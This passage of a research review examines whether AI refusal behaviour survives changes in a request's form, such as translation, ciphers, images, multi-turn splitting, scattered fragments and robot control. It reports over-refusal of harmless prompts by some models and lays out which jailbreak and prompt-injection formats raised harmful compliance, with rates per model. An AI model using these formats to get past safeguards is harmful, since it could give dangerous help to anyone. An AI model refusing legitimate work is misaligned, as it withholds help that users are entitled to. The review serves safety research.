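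Partial translation has a larger effect on refusal when a model reads the second language poorly. Ifebi and colleagues translated only the words that distinguished a harmful request from its harmless counterpart. With those words in Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 82% of the requests. It may have answered the English part without understanding the words that made the request harmful.

### Ten languages and human judges

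The broadest test with human judges came from public bodies in Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe testing Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. The exercise took place in the months up to February 2025, so the models were already old when the report appeared.

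The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. On average, human annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't identify which model got which score. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it.

The gaps were much larger for prompt injection, in which part of a prompt tries to override an earlier instruction, such as one to keep a password secret. Against one model, it succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other, it succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. Across the two models, the Korean and English versions of an attack had different outcomes in 127 cases. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of these and only in English in 29, whereas instability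 alone would have produced an even split.

These prompts combine a change of language with pressure from the wording, so they don't show that a plain harmful request works better in Korean. On ordinary questions about private information, both models were 6 to 8 points safer in French than in English.

The exercise had no separate test of comprehension, and some responses were acceptable only because the model had misunderstood. In one French prompt, a model was told to avoid subjects such as space travel and given an enciphered question about the first crewed Moon landing. It deciphered this as a question about the world's largest country, and the response counted as acceptable. The Telugu annotator reported that many responses were harmless because they had nothing to do with the prompt.

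The annotators also checked an automatic judge, which disagreed with them on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In one Japanese test with 400 responses per model, people found 81 unacceptable responses from one model and 30 from the other. The judge flagged 41 and 11 of these, respectively, and no acceptable responses. It often missed harmful detail that followed a warning.

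The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry group's brief, cites this exercise and recommends validating a judge separately in each language. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, so the true disagreement may have been even larger.

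## Conversation turns, images, scattered fragments and robot commands

A request can also keep its wording but reach the model differently, such as over several messages or partly as a picture. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) compared such formats and defined what it would mean for safety to carry over between them. Two studies from 2026 tested larger changes. In one, the model had to work out a harmful aim from scattered facts, and in the other it controlled a robot instead of answering in chat.

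### Safety across linked inputs

Broomfield and colleagues start with two sets of inputs, such as requests in English and the same requests in Welsh. They link each input in one set to exactly one input in the other. Linked inputs must have the same meaning and be equally harmful. A model is safe across the link if a safe response to one member of a pair guarantees a safe response to the other:

response to x is safe ⇔ response to y is safe, for every linked pair (x, y)

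This standard is demanding, because one exception breaks the guarantee. All five large models in the paraphrase study failed it.

The standard is also too easy to meet. A model can pass by giving harmful help in both forms or by refusing everything. A model that refuses in plain text but can't read the other form also passes if its confused answers count as safe.

### One message or several

Broomfield and colleagues built 4,136 harmful instructions from AdvBench and gave each one to models both in a single message and split across several. Both versions used a word-substitution cipher to hide the words that revealed the harm, because requests without a cipher almost never succeeded in early trials. The comparison therefore measures the effect of splitting a request that is already enciphered. All the models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

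On average, the models gave harmful help on 21.0% of requests sent in one message and 24.1% of those split across several. Among the requests the models understood, the rates were 29.1% and 36.3%. If every harmful answer came from a request the model understood, the models understood about 72% of the single-message requests and 66% of the split ones. Splitting a request seems to have made it slightly harder to understand, but made harmful help somewhat more likely when the model did understand it.

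As with paraphrases, similar averages can hide different failures. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attempts worked only in the multi-message format and 8.3% only in the single-message format. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but chance alone would not produce a five-to-one ratio between the formats.

The two versions also differ in more than layout, because in the longer conversation the model replies after each piece and has already written several cooperative messages by the time the full request is clear. Wei and colleagues pointed out that what a model has written affects what it writes next. These earlier messages could therefore raise compliance even if the model understands both versions equally well.

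### Text and images

For images, the researchers wrote 500 harmful instructions and put each one's harmful phrase into one picture of text or spread it over several. The table gives the rate of harmful help for pictures with plain white backgrounds.

| Model (2024) | Text only | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
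| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

Broomfield and colleagues report averages of 16.4% for one image and 28.4% for several, across different versions of the pictures. The second average includes a version with a colour-based cipher, which the first evidently leaves out. Without that version, the average for several images is about 24.7%, so the difference shrinks from 12 points to 8. The differences between models are much larger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed only when the phrase was in several images, while Gemini 1.5 Flash failed most often with one.

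The image prompts also included instructions about how to answer, one of which discouraged the model from restating the hidden phrase. Li and colleagues found that restating a coded request restored much of the lost refusal, so this instruction may account for part of the increase over plain text.

### Two meanings of zero

The evaluator scored each response from 0 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as harmful help. A score of 0 meant the model had either refused or failed to decode the request, so subtracting the rate of harmful help from 100% doesn't give the refusal rate.

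Gemini 1.5 Flash gave no harmful help with requests in Welsh text. It understood 62.7% of them, so it must have declined or avoided many requests that it could read. When the Welsh words were spread over several images, it gave harmful help with only 2% of requests, but it understood none of them, so this similarly low rate is not evidence of refusal.

Across the six models, comprehension of Welsh and Tamil requests fell from 44.8% in text to 2.8% in images. The models also gave harmful help less often for these images (8.6%) than for English ones (22.4%), and poor comprehension is the obvious explanation.

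GPT-4o supposedly gave harmful help with 86% of the Welsh requests in a single image, although it understood only 3.6% of them. Either one of the figures is wrong, or the evaluator gave credit for harmful text that didn't answer the request.

The researchers also tested 90 harmless instructions in two of the image formats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69.4% of these 180 prompts, while GPT-4o refused 12.8%. On harmful requests in the same formats, Claude gave harmful help with 13% and GPT-4o with 44%. The harm gap was therefore at most 87 − 69 = 18 points for Claude and 56 − 13 = 43 points for GPT-4o. These upper limits assume that every other response to a harmful request was a refusal, but some were probably failures to decode. Claude looked safest on harmful requests but was probably worse than GPT-4o at telling them from harmless ones.

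That 69.4% may include some failures to read the images, since the researchers scored the harmless prompts with the same evaluator. They also didn't report a refusal rate for the same harmless instructions in plain text, so it's unclear how much of the over-refusal came from the format.

### Rewriting the input as plain English

If a model refuses reliably in plain English, one defence is to turn every input into plain English first. Broomfield and colleagues' guardrail asks a model to restate the input as a simple instruction without answering it. The main model then responds to the restatement. If it refuses, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, the main model answers the original input.

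The researchers used GPT-4o for both steps and tested it on the two image formats that had worked best against it. The table also includes NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filtering system from Nvidia.

| System | Harmful help | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with rewriting | 6% | 17% |

This is better evidence about generalization than the attack rates are. GPT-4o could read most of these images well enough to restate the requests, and it refused most of the requests once they were in plain English. So misreading can't be the main reason it failed to refuse the images.

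The guardrail depends on the rewriting model understanding the input at least as well as the main model does. If the restatement leaves out the harmful part, the main model will accept it and then answer the original. The method also needs up to two extra model calls for each input. Tests on two formats can't show how well it handles others.

### An aim the model has to infer

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. In the control condition, the full request appeared as one statement in the input. In the others, a model had turned the request into two, three or four fragments, none of which stated the whole aim. The user always gave the same neutral instruction to put the inserted facts together. The researchers presented the fragments alone or scattered them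 through up to 64,000 tokens of text from old books.

A judge rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning the response completely fulfilled the harmful request, counted as unsafe. The table shows the average share of responses that counted as safe.

| How the aim appeared | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two fragments | 60% | 46% | 45% |
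| Three fragments | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four fragments | 52% | 40% | 40% |

The safe shares include more than refusals. A response that contained clearly prohibited material but didn't quite fulfill the request got a 4 and counted as safe, as did a confused response. Qwen3-Next 80B's safe share on four fragments rose from 29% to 64% as the text grew longer. The model may have refused more often or lost track of the fragments.

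Fu and colleagues measured competence on harmless tasks in the same format, but only for three models. They wrote harmless aims from the same subject areas and split them in the same ways. GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 3 Flash reconstructed these aims from the fragments 95 to 100% of the time. With harmful fragments in 64,000 tokens of text, the share of safe responses was 40 to 53% for GPT-OSS 20B, 37 to 44% for GPT-OSS 120B and 2 to 14% for Gemini 3 Flash. The accuracy figures are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 harmless tasks per condition. Even so, a failure to find and combine the fragments can't explain why these models complied so often.

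The results for the other 12 models still show a loss of safety, because a model must understand a harmful request to fulfil it completely. But without a test on harmless requests, nobody can tell how many of the safe responses came from models that understood the request's aim and declined.

### Where a change of form ends

Splitting a request over several messages counts as a change of form, because anyone can restore the request by joining the pieces in order. Ciphers, such as Li and colleagues' letter codes, and pictures of text also count, because someone who doesn't know what the request is about could still recover the original words by following a fixed rule.

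No such rule turns Fu and colleagues' fragments back into the request. The model has to consider the facts together and infer what someone would want. With four fragments, it also has to supply a linking idea that none of them states. An independent judge model rated 295 of the 300 sets of fragments as implying an aim equivalent to the original request. But a text that implies an aim differs in meaning from one that requests it, so the pairs don't clearly meet Broomfield and colleagues' condition for linked inputs.

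The fragments could also include technical details, whereas an AdvBench request only asks for instructions. A model that received the fragments could therefore mostly reorganize what was already there instead of providing the harmful knowledge itself. This makes the two conditions hard to compare, because the model's task differs and so does the amount of new help a compliant answer gives.

That difference may matter more than the reasoning. With no added text, the average safe share fell from 100% to 60% when the model only had to read two statements in sequence. Using four fragments and a missing link lowered it by 8 more points. A useful control would put all the supplied details in a single passage, followed by the same neutral question. If models complied just as often, having to infer the aim wouldn't be the main cause of the drop.

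Reasoning still matters, particularly for recognizing harm. With the longest texts, GPT-OSS 120B responded safely 12% of the time at low reasoning effort and 63% at high effort. Fu and colleagues also read GPT-OSS 20B's written reasoning in the 16,000-token condition. In 72.7% of responses at low effort and 13.0% at high effort, the model combined the fragments, failed to recognize the aim as harmful, and responded unsafely.

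Whether this counts as a capability-safety gap therefore depends on what comprehension includes. The three models could reconstruct the aim, and refusal clearly lagged behind that ability. But reconstructing a harmless aim doesn't test whether a model notices that another aim is harmful, and noticing often took more thought than the model gave it. A system prompt telling models to consider the harm in the combined information raised GPT-4.1's share of safe responses from 20% to 76% and GPT-5.2's from 78% to 99%, so these models could often recognize the harm when told to look for it. The prompt also raised GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive queries from 2.3% to 13.3%.

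### From chat to a robot arm

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven recent models five unsafe tasks for a two-armed robot. One was to stab a doll, and the other four sounded ordinary but were dangerous because of the objects involved, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The researchers asked the models for instructions or a plan in text, then let them control a simulated robot in several ways.

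| How the model took part | Refused |
|---|---|
| Text: a user asks for instructions | 73% |
| Text: the model is told it controls a robot and gives a plan | 84% |
| Writes a program for the robot | 25% |
| Sees camera images and sets gripper positions | 19% |
| The same, with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| Sees camera images and sets joint angles | 19% |

Six of the models also controlled a real robot. They refused 18% of 612 trials when setting gripper positions, close to the rate in simulation. Three of them also set joint angles and refused 41% of 252 trials, compared with 31% in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every text request and GPT-6 Sol had refused 76% of them, but neither refused any of their 201 trials on the real robot.

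In chat, the user named the dangerous object, but on the robot the model usually had to recognize it from a camera image and then predict what would happen, which resembles inferring an aim from fragments. GPT-6 Sol never recognized the doll as a doll, so its trials are poor evidence that refusal failed to generalize.

The condition with a list of objects removes much of this difficulty. For the burner and two other tasks with hidden hazards, models given the list refused 172 of 210 text requests when they believed they controlled a robot. With the same list, they refused none when they actually controlled the simulated robot. They could connect these objects with danger in text, so missing names can't explain the change. With the list, GPT-5.6 Sol likewise refused to stab the doll in every text sample but attempted it in every simulated trial.

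The models' written output during the real trials suggests that they often didn't think about consequences while acting. In 174 trials where a model complied with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels naming two cleaning products in 21 of 22 trials with gripper control and still tried to mix them in 18 of those 21.

Models may refuse less when they have tools, even without cameras or unfamiliar objects. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) found that refusal fell by 15.5 to 84.4 points in eight open models when they were given software tools and told to carry out the same harmful requests.

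### Harmless tasks for the robot

Sun and colleagues found that these models refused far less often when controlling a robot than in chat. But they report no harmless control tasks, so their results can't show how the harm gap changed or how many refusals were reactions to harm. GPT-6 Astra refused half of its real trials with the toaster under joint control, saying it couldn't check that the toaster was unplugged and cool. It might have refused a harmless task, such as putting bread in the toaster, for the same reason.

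*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a related study with some of the same researchers, measured competence separately by testing nine models on six harmless tasks with the same type of robot. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, stacked bowls successfully in at least 70% of trials. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, did so in at most 25%. The two models that refused nothing on the real robot were thus among the weakest at controlling it, and many of their attempts at harmful tasks may have failed for that reason. Low competence can't fully explain why models refused less when controlling the robot than in text, because the more skilful models did so too.

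These scores can't replace a benign arm, because competence varies widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of trials on 42 simulated tasks in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), but in 92.1% of trials in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026). Refusal also depends more on recognizing hazards than on skill at moving objects, and a model that can stack bowls may not be able to tell that a can is pressurized.

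A better control would use the same scenes and objects with harmless instructions, such as moving the can to a shelf. The researchers could count refusals and completed tasks, and separately ask the model to name each object in the camera images and predict what the harmful action would do. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) already includes part of this control. Its judge scores models' responses to harmless robot instructions from 1 to 5 for unhelpfulness, and counts a 4 or 5 as over-refusal.

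## Safety training in one form, tests in another

Most models in the earlier experiments had already finished their safety training, and outsiders rarely know which forms of request that training covered. A more direct test is to teach a model to refuse in one form and then measure its behaviour in another. The Tülu 3 stages can't serve as this test because each stage changed much more than the safety examples. Li and colleagues tried the test on a small scale by adding refusals to their code lessons, and found that refusals in plain text barely reduced harmful help in code. Larger experiments suggest that refusal transfers poorly between artificial forms but can transfer fairly well between languages.

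### Refusals taught in a language game

A language game is a rule for playfully altering words, as in Pig Latin. In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested four existing games and eight invented ones, which insert characters into words, reorder letters or substitute letters. In one of the existing games, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful help with about 12% of requests and Llama 3.1 70B with about 70%. The larger model probably understood more of the requests.

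The researchers then fine-tuned the 70B model with LoRA on one invented form at a time. Each training set contained 300 harmful requests with refusals and 810 ordinary questions with answers, all in the same form. The ordinary questions were meant to discourage the model from refusing everything. The table shows how often the model gave harmful help. The first column has two figures because the researchers tested the original model on two collections of requests, SALAD-Bench and AdvBench.

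| Form of the request | Before fine-tuning | After lessons in this form | After lessons in one other form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion A | 91% / 95% | 2% | 42–51% |
| Insertion B | 66% / 70% | 2% | 26–37% |
| Insertion C | 80% / 80% | 4% | 28–40% |
| Reordering A | 84% / 83% | 3% | 23–29% |
| Reordering B | 74% / 79% | 6% | 41–51% |
| Reordering C | 51% / 51% | 8% | 47–53% |
| Substitution A | 55% / 60% | 2% | 65–72% |
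| Substitution B | 25% / 22% | 1% | 68–75% |

Long and colleagues conclude that the effect of the safety training is largely confined to the form in which the model learned to refuse. The training worked far better in that form than in any other, but it also had some wider effect. Harmful help fell by roughly a third to two thirds in five of the other forms, stayed level in one, and rose in two.

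Similarity between forms made little difference. Insertion B and Insertion C differ only in the extra characters they use and in which letters those characters precede. Safety training in one reduced harmful help in the other slightly more than training in any other form did, but the rate of harmful help was still 26% or 28%, depending on which form was used for training.

Safety training also failed to carry over to smaller changes in form. After learning to refuse in Insertion A, the model gave harmful help with 2% of requests in that form. When the researchers kept the rule but inserted different characters, the rate was between 75% and 98%, higher than the 42–51% in Insertion A after safety training in quite different forms. Perhaps the 810 answered questions taught the model to read and answer text with this structure, while the refusals became tied to the exact characters. Fine-tuning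 another copy on the answered questions alone would test this.

Training on more forms didn't help either. A model that had learned to refuse in the seven other forms still gave harmful help with 76% of requests in Insertion A, a higher rate than after training on any one of those forms alone.

### Comprehension and pressure in the language games

Long and colleagues write that models fully understand the altered requests, but they report no scores for decoding or for answering harmless questions. A 98% rate of harmful help is evidence of comprehension, since a model could hardly help that often without understanding most of the requests. The low rates are harder to interpret because the human annotators counted refusals, safe alternatives and irrelevant answers all as failures. For example, harmful help in Substitution B rose from about 25% to about 70%, but the model may have become either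 better at reading this form or less likely to refuse requests written in it.

The researchers also didn't test harmless requests after the fine-tuning. A model that refused everything in the form it had practised would have produced the same 1–8%. The ordinary questions in the lessons make blanket refusal less likely but don't rule it out.

The prompts also complicate the results. They explained the rule, which made comprehension easier, but they pressed the model to answer and told it not to restate the request in standard English. Li and colleagues found that restating coded requests brought back much of the lost refusal, so this instruction probably raised compliance rates. In another part of the language-game study, a language model invented the rules, and the requests in two of the published examples were still in ordinary English. The models complied anyway, so the prompt's wording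 must have been responsible in those cases. But pressure from the wording can't easily explain why the fine-tuned models did so much better on the form they had practised than on the others, because they faced the same pressure in every form.

### English lessons and other languages

Results for natural languages are more encouraging. Aziz and colleagues had restored some refusals by adjusting a model's internal signals while it ran. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead trained the parts of the model that seem to produce refusals, and compared training in English with training in several languages.

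The researchers first looked for internal units that contribute more to refusing harmful requests than to answering ordinary ones. They then linked units in neighbouring layers that tend to be active together or that affect each other, and called these links safety pathways. Some of the English pathways also appeared in other languages. When they replaced the activity on these shared pathways with its average for harmless requests, Qwen3 8B's rate of harmful help in languages other than English rose from 32.5% to 91.7%. Doing the same to an equal number of random links left the rate at 32.3%.

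The training experiment changed only the weights on the English pathways, which are less than 1% of the model. The table gives the average rate of harmful help across languages on two sets of translated requests.

| Model and test | Before | English lessons only | Lessons in several languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 12.3% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
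| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 22.8% or 14.4% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 15.2% or 28.1% | 23.4% | 8.3% |

For Gemma, safety training in English alone achieved 84% of the reduction on MultiJail that training in several languages did. Gemma's rate in English was only 2.5% to begin with, so almost all of this reduction must have come from other languages, which means that refusal learned in English transferred to them.

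The results for Qwen3 are less clear. For each test, Miao and colleagues give two different rates before safety training, from comparisons that should cover different sets of languages but have identical rates after it. Training in English may therefore have made Qwen3 somewhat less safe or slightly safer on MultiJail. In either case, it left Qwen3 much less safe than training in several languages did.

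The researchers offer a mathematical account of when English lessons should help. For one small training step, it gives

change in the other language's error ≈ −η (g_English · g_other + α ‖g_other‖²)

The error measures how far the model is from producing the safe answers. Each g is a gradient, a list of how much the error in that language changes with each weight on the shared pathways. The step size is η, and α sets how much training in the other language counts. With English training only, α is 0, so the error in the other language falls only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If they are at right angles, English training doesn't change that error, and if they point in opposing directions, it increases it. Training in the other language adds a term that can only reduce the error.

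Related measurements on the shared pathways showed some agreement between English and every other language tested, though the agreement was generally weaker for languages with less pretraining text. That would explain partial transfer, but the formula covers only one small step and assumes that weights outside a language's pathways barely matter.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Gemma on all but one language and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for five languages. The average rate of harmful responses on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. It fell from 10.2% to 1.9% in Korean, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. Small differences deserve caution here too, because the study's main results give Gemma's starting rate in Bengali as 20.3% rather than 13.0%.

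Transfer was far better here than in the language games, where safety training in seven forms left the eighth at 76%. Pretraining may already have connected Korean and English, while an invented rule for inserting characters has no such connection. The tests also differed in that Gemma already avoided giving harmful help on about 90% of the requests before the safety training, and the language-game prompts put much more pressure on the model.

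Transfer can also depend on the fine-tuning method, as well as the training examples. With training examples in several languages, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning reduced Qwen3's rate on MultiJail only from 28.1% to 24.9%, while training the English pathways reduced it to 8.3%. For Gemma, the two methods did equally well. So if an experiment tries only one fine-tuning method and finds no transfer, the same examples might still work with another.

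### Did the multilingual lessons cost anything?

A loss of comprehension doesn't seem to explain the improvement after the multilingual lessons. On translated mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.7% before the pathway training and 40.9% after it. Its score on a translated academic exam fell from 51.9% to 51.4%. Qwen3's scores rose by about a point or less. But these tests measure general ability in the languages, not whether the models understood the harmful requests.

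Miao and colleagues checked over-refusal with the harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after multilingual lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.6% | 5.6% |

The lessons evidently didn't teach Gemma or Llama to refuse indiscriminately. Qwen3's refusals more than tripled, though from a low level. XSTest is in English, so it can't measure over-refusal in Bengali or Swahili. The models refused fewer than 1% of the translated exam questions, but those questions rarely look dangerous. The researchers report no over-refusal results for models given only English lessons, so some of Gemma's apparent transfer could be a general increase in refusals.

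### Decoding first, then applying the policy

A model that first works out what a request says may not need to learn refusal separately in every form. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models, relies on this kind of reasoning. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful without any safety data. It then puts the relevant safety policy in the model's instructions and collects answers whose written reasoning refers to that policy. It fine-tunes the model on these examples with the policy removed from the instructions, so the model has to learn the policy itself. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a second model, which can see the policy, rates highly.

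OpenAI reports strong generalization to safety scenarios outside the training distribution. It also found that o1 resisted attacks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless XSTest prompts, so better safety doesn't have to come with more over-refusal.

OpenAI's summary gives one example of an encoded request, the ROT13 message about payments. o1 decoded the message in its reasoning, so it understood the request. The summary gives no refusal rates for encoded or non-English prompts and doesn't specify whether the safety training included them.

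When told not to print the decoded message, o1 still reasoned about it, so the similar instruction in the language-game study might matter less for reasoning models. But reasoning doesn't guarantee a refusal, since Gemini 3 Flash, which can also reason, complied with half of the harmful requests in one of Li and colleagues' tests.

*Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* makes a related argument for training models to reason from safety guidelines. In its experiments, models with ordinary refusal training answered each unfamiliar attack several times, and the best response was kept. Safety improved significantly as the number of samples grew. The paper concludes that the models have enough safety knowledge, but that refusal training doesn't bring it out consistently.

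The sampling result is weaker evidence than it seems, because choosing the best of many samples can make an occasional refusal look reliable. If a model refused 20% of the time at random, the chance of at least one refusal in ten independent samples would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Running the same procedure on matched harmless requests would show whether the refusals depended on the requests being harmful.

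### Why safe behaviour might transfer less

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that this failure may be partly due to the nature of safety itself, not just to how developers train for it. They study agents that learn by imitating a teacher on some tasks and then face new ones. They claim that the right action depends on the task in a more complicated way when the agent must be safe than when safety is ignored.

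They prove a version of this for a simple control problem. A system's next state depends on its current state, the agent's action and an outside disturbance, through matrices A, B and D. The task is a matrix Q that determines which deviations from zero are penalized most, and a matrix R sets the penalty for acting. Each task has a best controller K(Q), which turns the current state into an action. The unsafe controller is the best one on average, while the safe controller is the best against the worst possible disturbance.

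The proof compares how sharply the two controllers change when the task changes. The measure is the Lipschitz constant:

Lip(K) = the largest possible value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ ÷ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

A large value means that two similar tasks can need very different controllers, which generally makes it harder to learn the right controller for a new task from examples. Under certain conditions on the system,

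Lip(K_safe) ≥ c × Lip(K_unsafe), where c = a³ ÷ [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖)]

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the matrices are aligned. If a, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, then c is 1 ÷ (6‖A‖). With ‖A‖ = 0.05, c is about 3.3, so the safe controller is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task. With ‖A‖ = 0.2, c is only 0.83, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the safe controller is more sensitive. In simulations the safe controller was always more sensitive, even when the conditions of the theorem didn't hold.

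The researchers also trained a small neural network to fly a simulated quadcopter and trained Llama 3.2 1B to use customer-management software. In the software experiment, the teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without safety rules such as warning the user about an invalid email address. The table shows how far each student's actions were from its teacher's. These errors can be compared only within one setting.

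| Setting and teacher | Error on practised tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter, avoids risky areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter, copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Software, ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Software, follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

In the software experiment, both students imitated their teachers about equally well on practised tasks, but the safe teacher was much harder to imitate on new ones. The safe teacher also had more rules to follow. A useful control would be a teacher with equally complicated rules unrelated to safety, such as recording each action in a particular format. If those rules transferred just as badly, the difficulty would come from the extra requirements rather than from safety itself.

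The theory has limited bearing on transformed requests. In Slutzky and colleagues' work, the correct action changes with the task, whereas encoding a request preserves its meaning, so the correct decision to refuse or help stays the same. A model that decodes the request first can apply the rule it has already learned. A refusal is also often simpler to produce than a helpful answer, but the safe actions in their experiments were at least as complicated as the unsafe ones. A Lipschitz constant is most informative about small changes to the input, while a code can alter almost every token.

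The experimental design would be easier to apply here than the theorem. Two copies of a model could learn from the same plain-text requests. One would learn from a teacher that refuses the harmful requests, and the other from a teacher that responds to them with a harmless but equally distinctive behaviour, such as answering in rhyme. If refusal disappeared more often than rhyming when the requests were written in code, that would be evidence that safe behaviour itself transfers less well.

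## How the cases differ and how to compute the gap

Two studies can test the same model on the same cipher and report very different losses of safety if they measure comprehension differently or subtract different figures. In the invented example below, the same set of responses gives a loss of 35, 55 or 67 percentage points, depending on the calculation.

### The designs side by side

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) gives the complete counts of refused, compliant and unclear answers from the Somali test. In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six large models 105 harmful requests in English and in six other forms, including Toki Pona, an invented language with a very small vocabulary. They judged comprehension from the answers to those same requests. The table compares these two designs with the main ones from earlier sections.

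| Study | Change of form | Comprehension measure | Safety measure | Benign arm | Same requests in both forms | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Base64, ROT13 and others | One harmless question | Refusal, harmful help, unclear output | One prompt | Yes | Three, from 2023 or earlier |
| Maskey and colleagues | Nine ciphers | Decoding accuracy | Lower decoding accuracy on harmful text | 78 texts, unmatched, decoding only | No plain-text test | Five, from 2024 |
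| Nikolić and colleagues | Translation and others | Accuracy on answered questions | Refusal of a taught subject | Most questions were harmless | Yes | Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Li and colleagues | Invented letter codes | Exams, harmless requests followed | Harmful help | 100 matched requests, four models | Yes | Small open and commercial models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Look-alike letters, mathematical bold | Decoding in both arms | Refusal | 100 matched requests | Yes | Four, 7–8 billion parameters |
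| Dahir | Somali | 50 harmless requests | Refusal, compliance, unclear output | Unmatched, Somali only | Yes | Four, 7–9 billion parameters |
| Akinode and colleagues | African languages | Help with harmless requests | Refusal, harmful help, off-target answers | Matched requests | Yes | Several, including Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Aziz and colleagues | 23 languages | Exam in four languages | Refusal | 500 everyday prompts, unmatched | Yes | Three, 7–9 billion parameters |
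| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | Paraphrase, Chinese, mixed, indirect | None | Refusal, harmful help | 250 prompts, unmatched | Yes | Five large models |
| Zhou and colleagues | Translation of part of a request | Picking out the parts, one model | Refusal, harmful help | 50 prompts, unmatched | Yes | Four |
| Broomfield and colleagues | Several turns, images, translation | Whether the model understood each request | Harmful help | 90 instructions, two image formats | Yes | Models from 2024 |
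| Fu and colleagues | Scattered fragments | Reconstructing harmless aims, three models | Share of safe responses | Competence only | Same aim, different content | 15 |
| Sun and colleagues | Robot control | None on the same tasks | Refusal | None | Same tasks | Seven |
| Long and colleagues | Language games | None | Harmful help | None after training | Yes | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Miao and colleagues | Several languages | Translated exams | Harmful help | English prompts only | Yes | Three, 8–9 billion parameters |
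| Jiang and colleagues | Toki Pona, two African languages, three encodings | Whether the answer took up the request | Harmful help | None | Yes | Six large models |

Zhang et al. and Akinode et al. came closest to a complete design. Both gave models matched harmful and harmless requests in both forms and counted refusals in each arm. Zhang et al. also tested decoding in both arms, but had to discard their figures on how often models gave harmful help. Akinode et al. counted harmful help, but their judge often disagreed with native speakers.

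Most of the other teams used harmless prompts that didn't match the harmful ones, tested harmless prompts in only one form, or didn't include any. Harmless prompts in English are a poor substitute for harmless prompts in the new form. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, an Olmo model refused 6.5% of harmless prompts in Amharic and 47.9% in Czech, so no single English refusal rate could approximate both.

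### An invented example

Suppose researchers give a model 100 harmful and 100 matched harmless requests, first in plain text and then in a cipher. They also ask the model to decode each enciphered request. The figures in this example are invented.

| Form of the request | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 95 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Cipher, model decoded the request | 24 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
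| Cipher, model did not decode it | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Cipher, all requests | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

The researchers also give the model an exam. It answers 90% of the questions correctly in plain text and 54% in the cipher.

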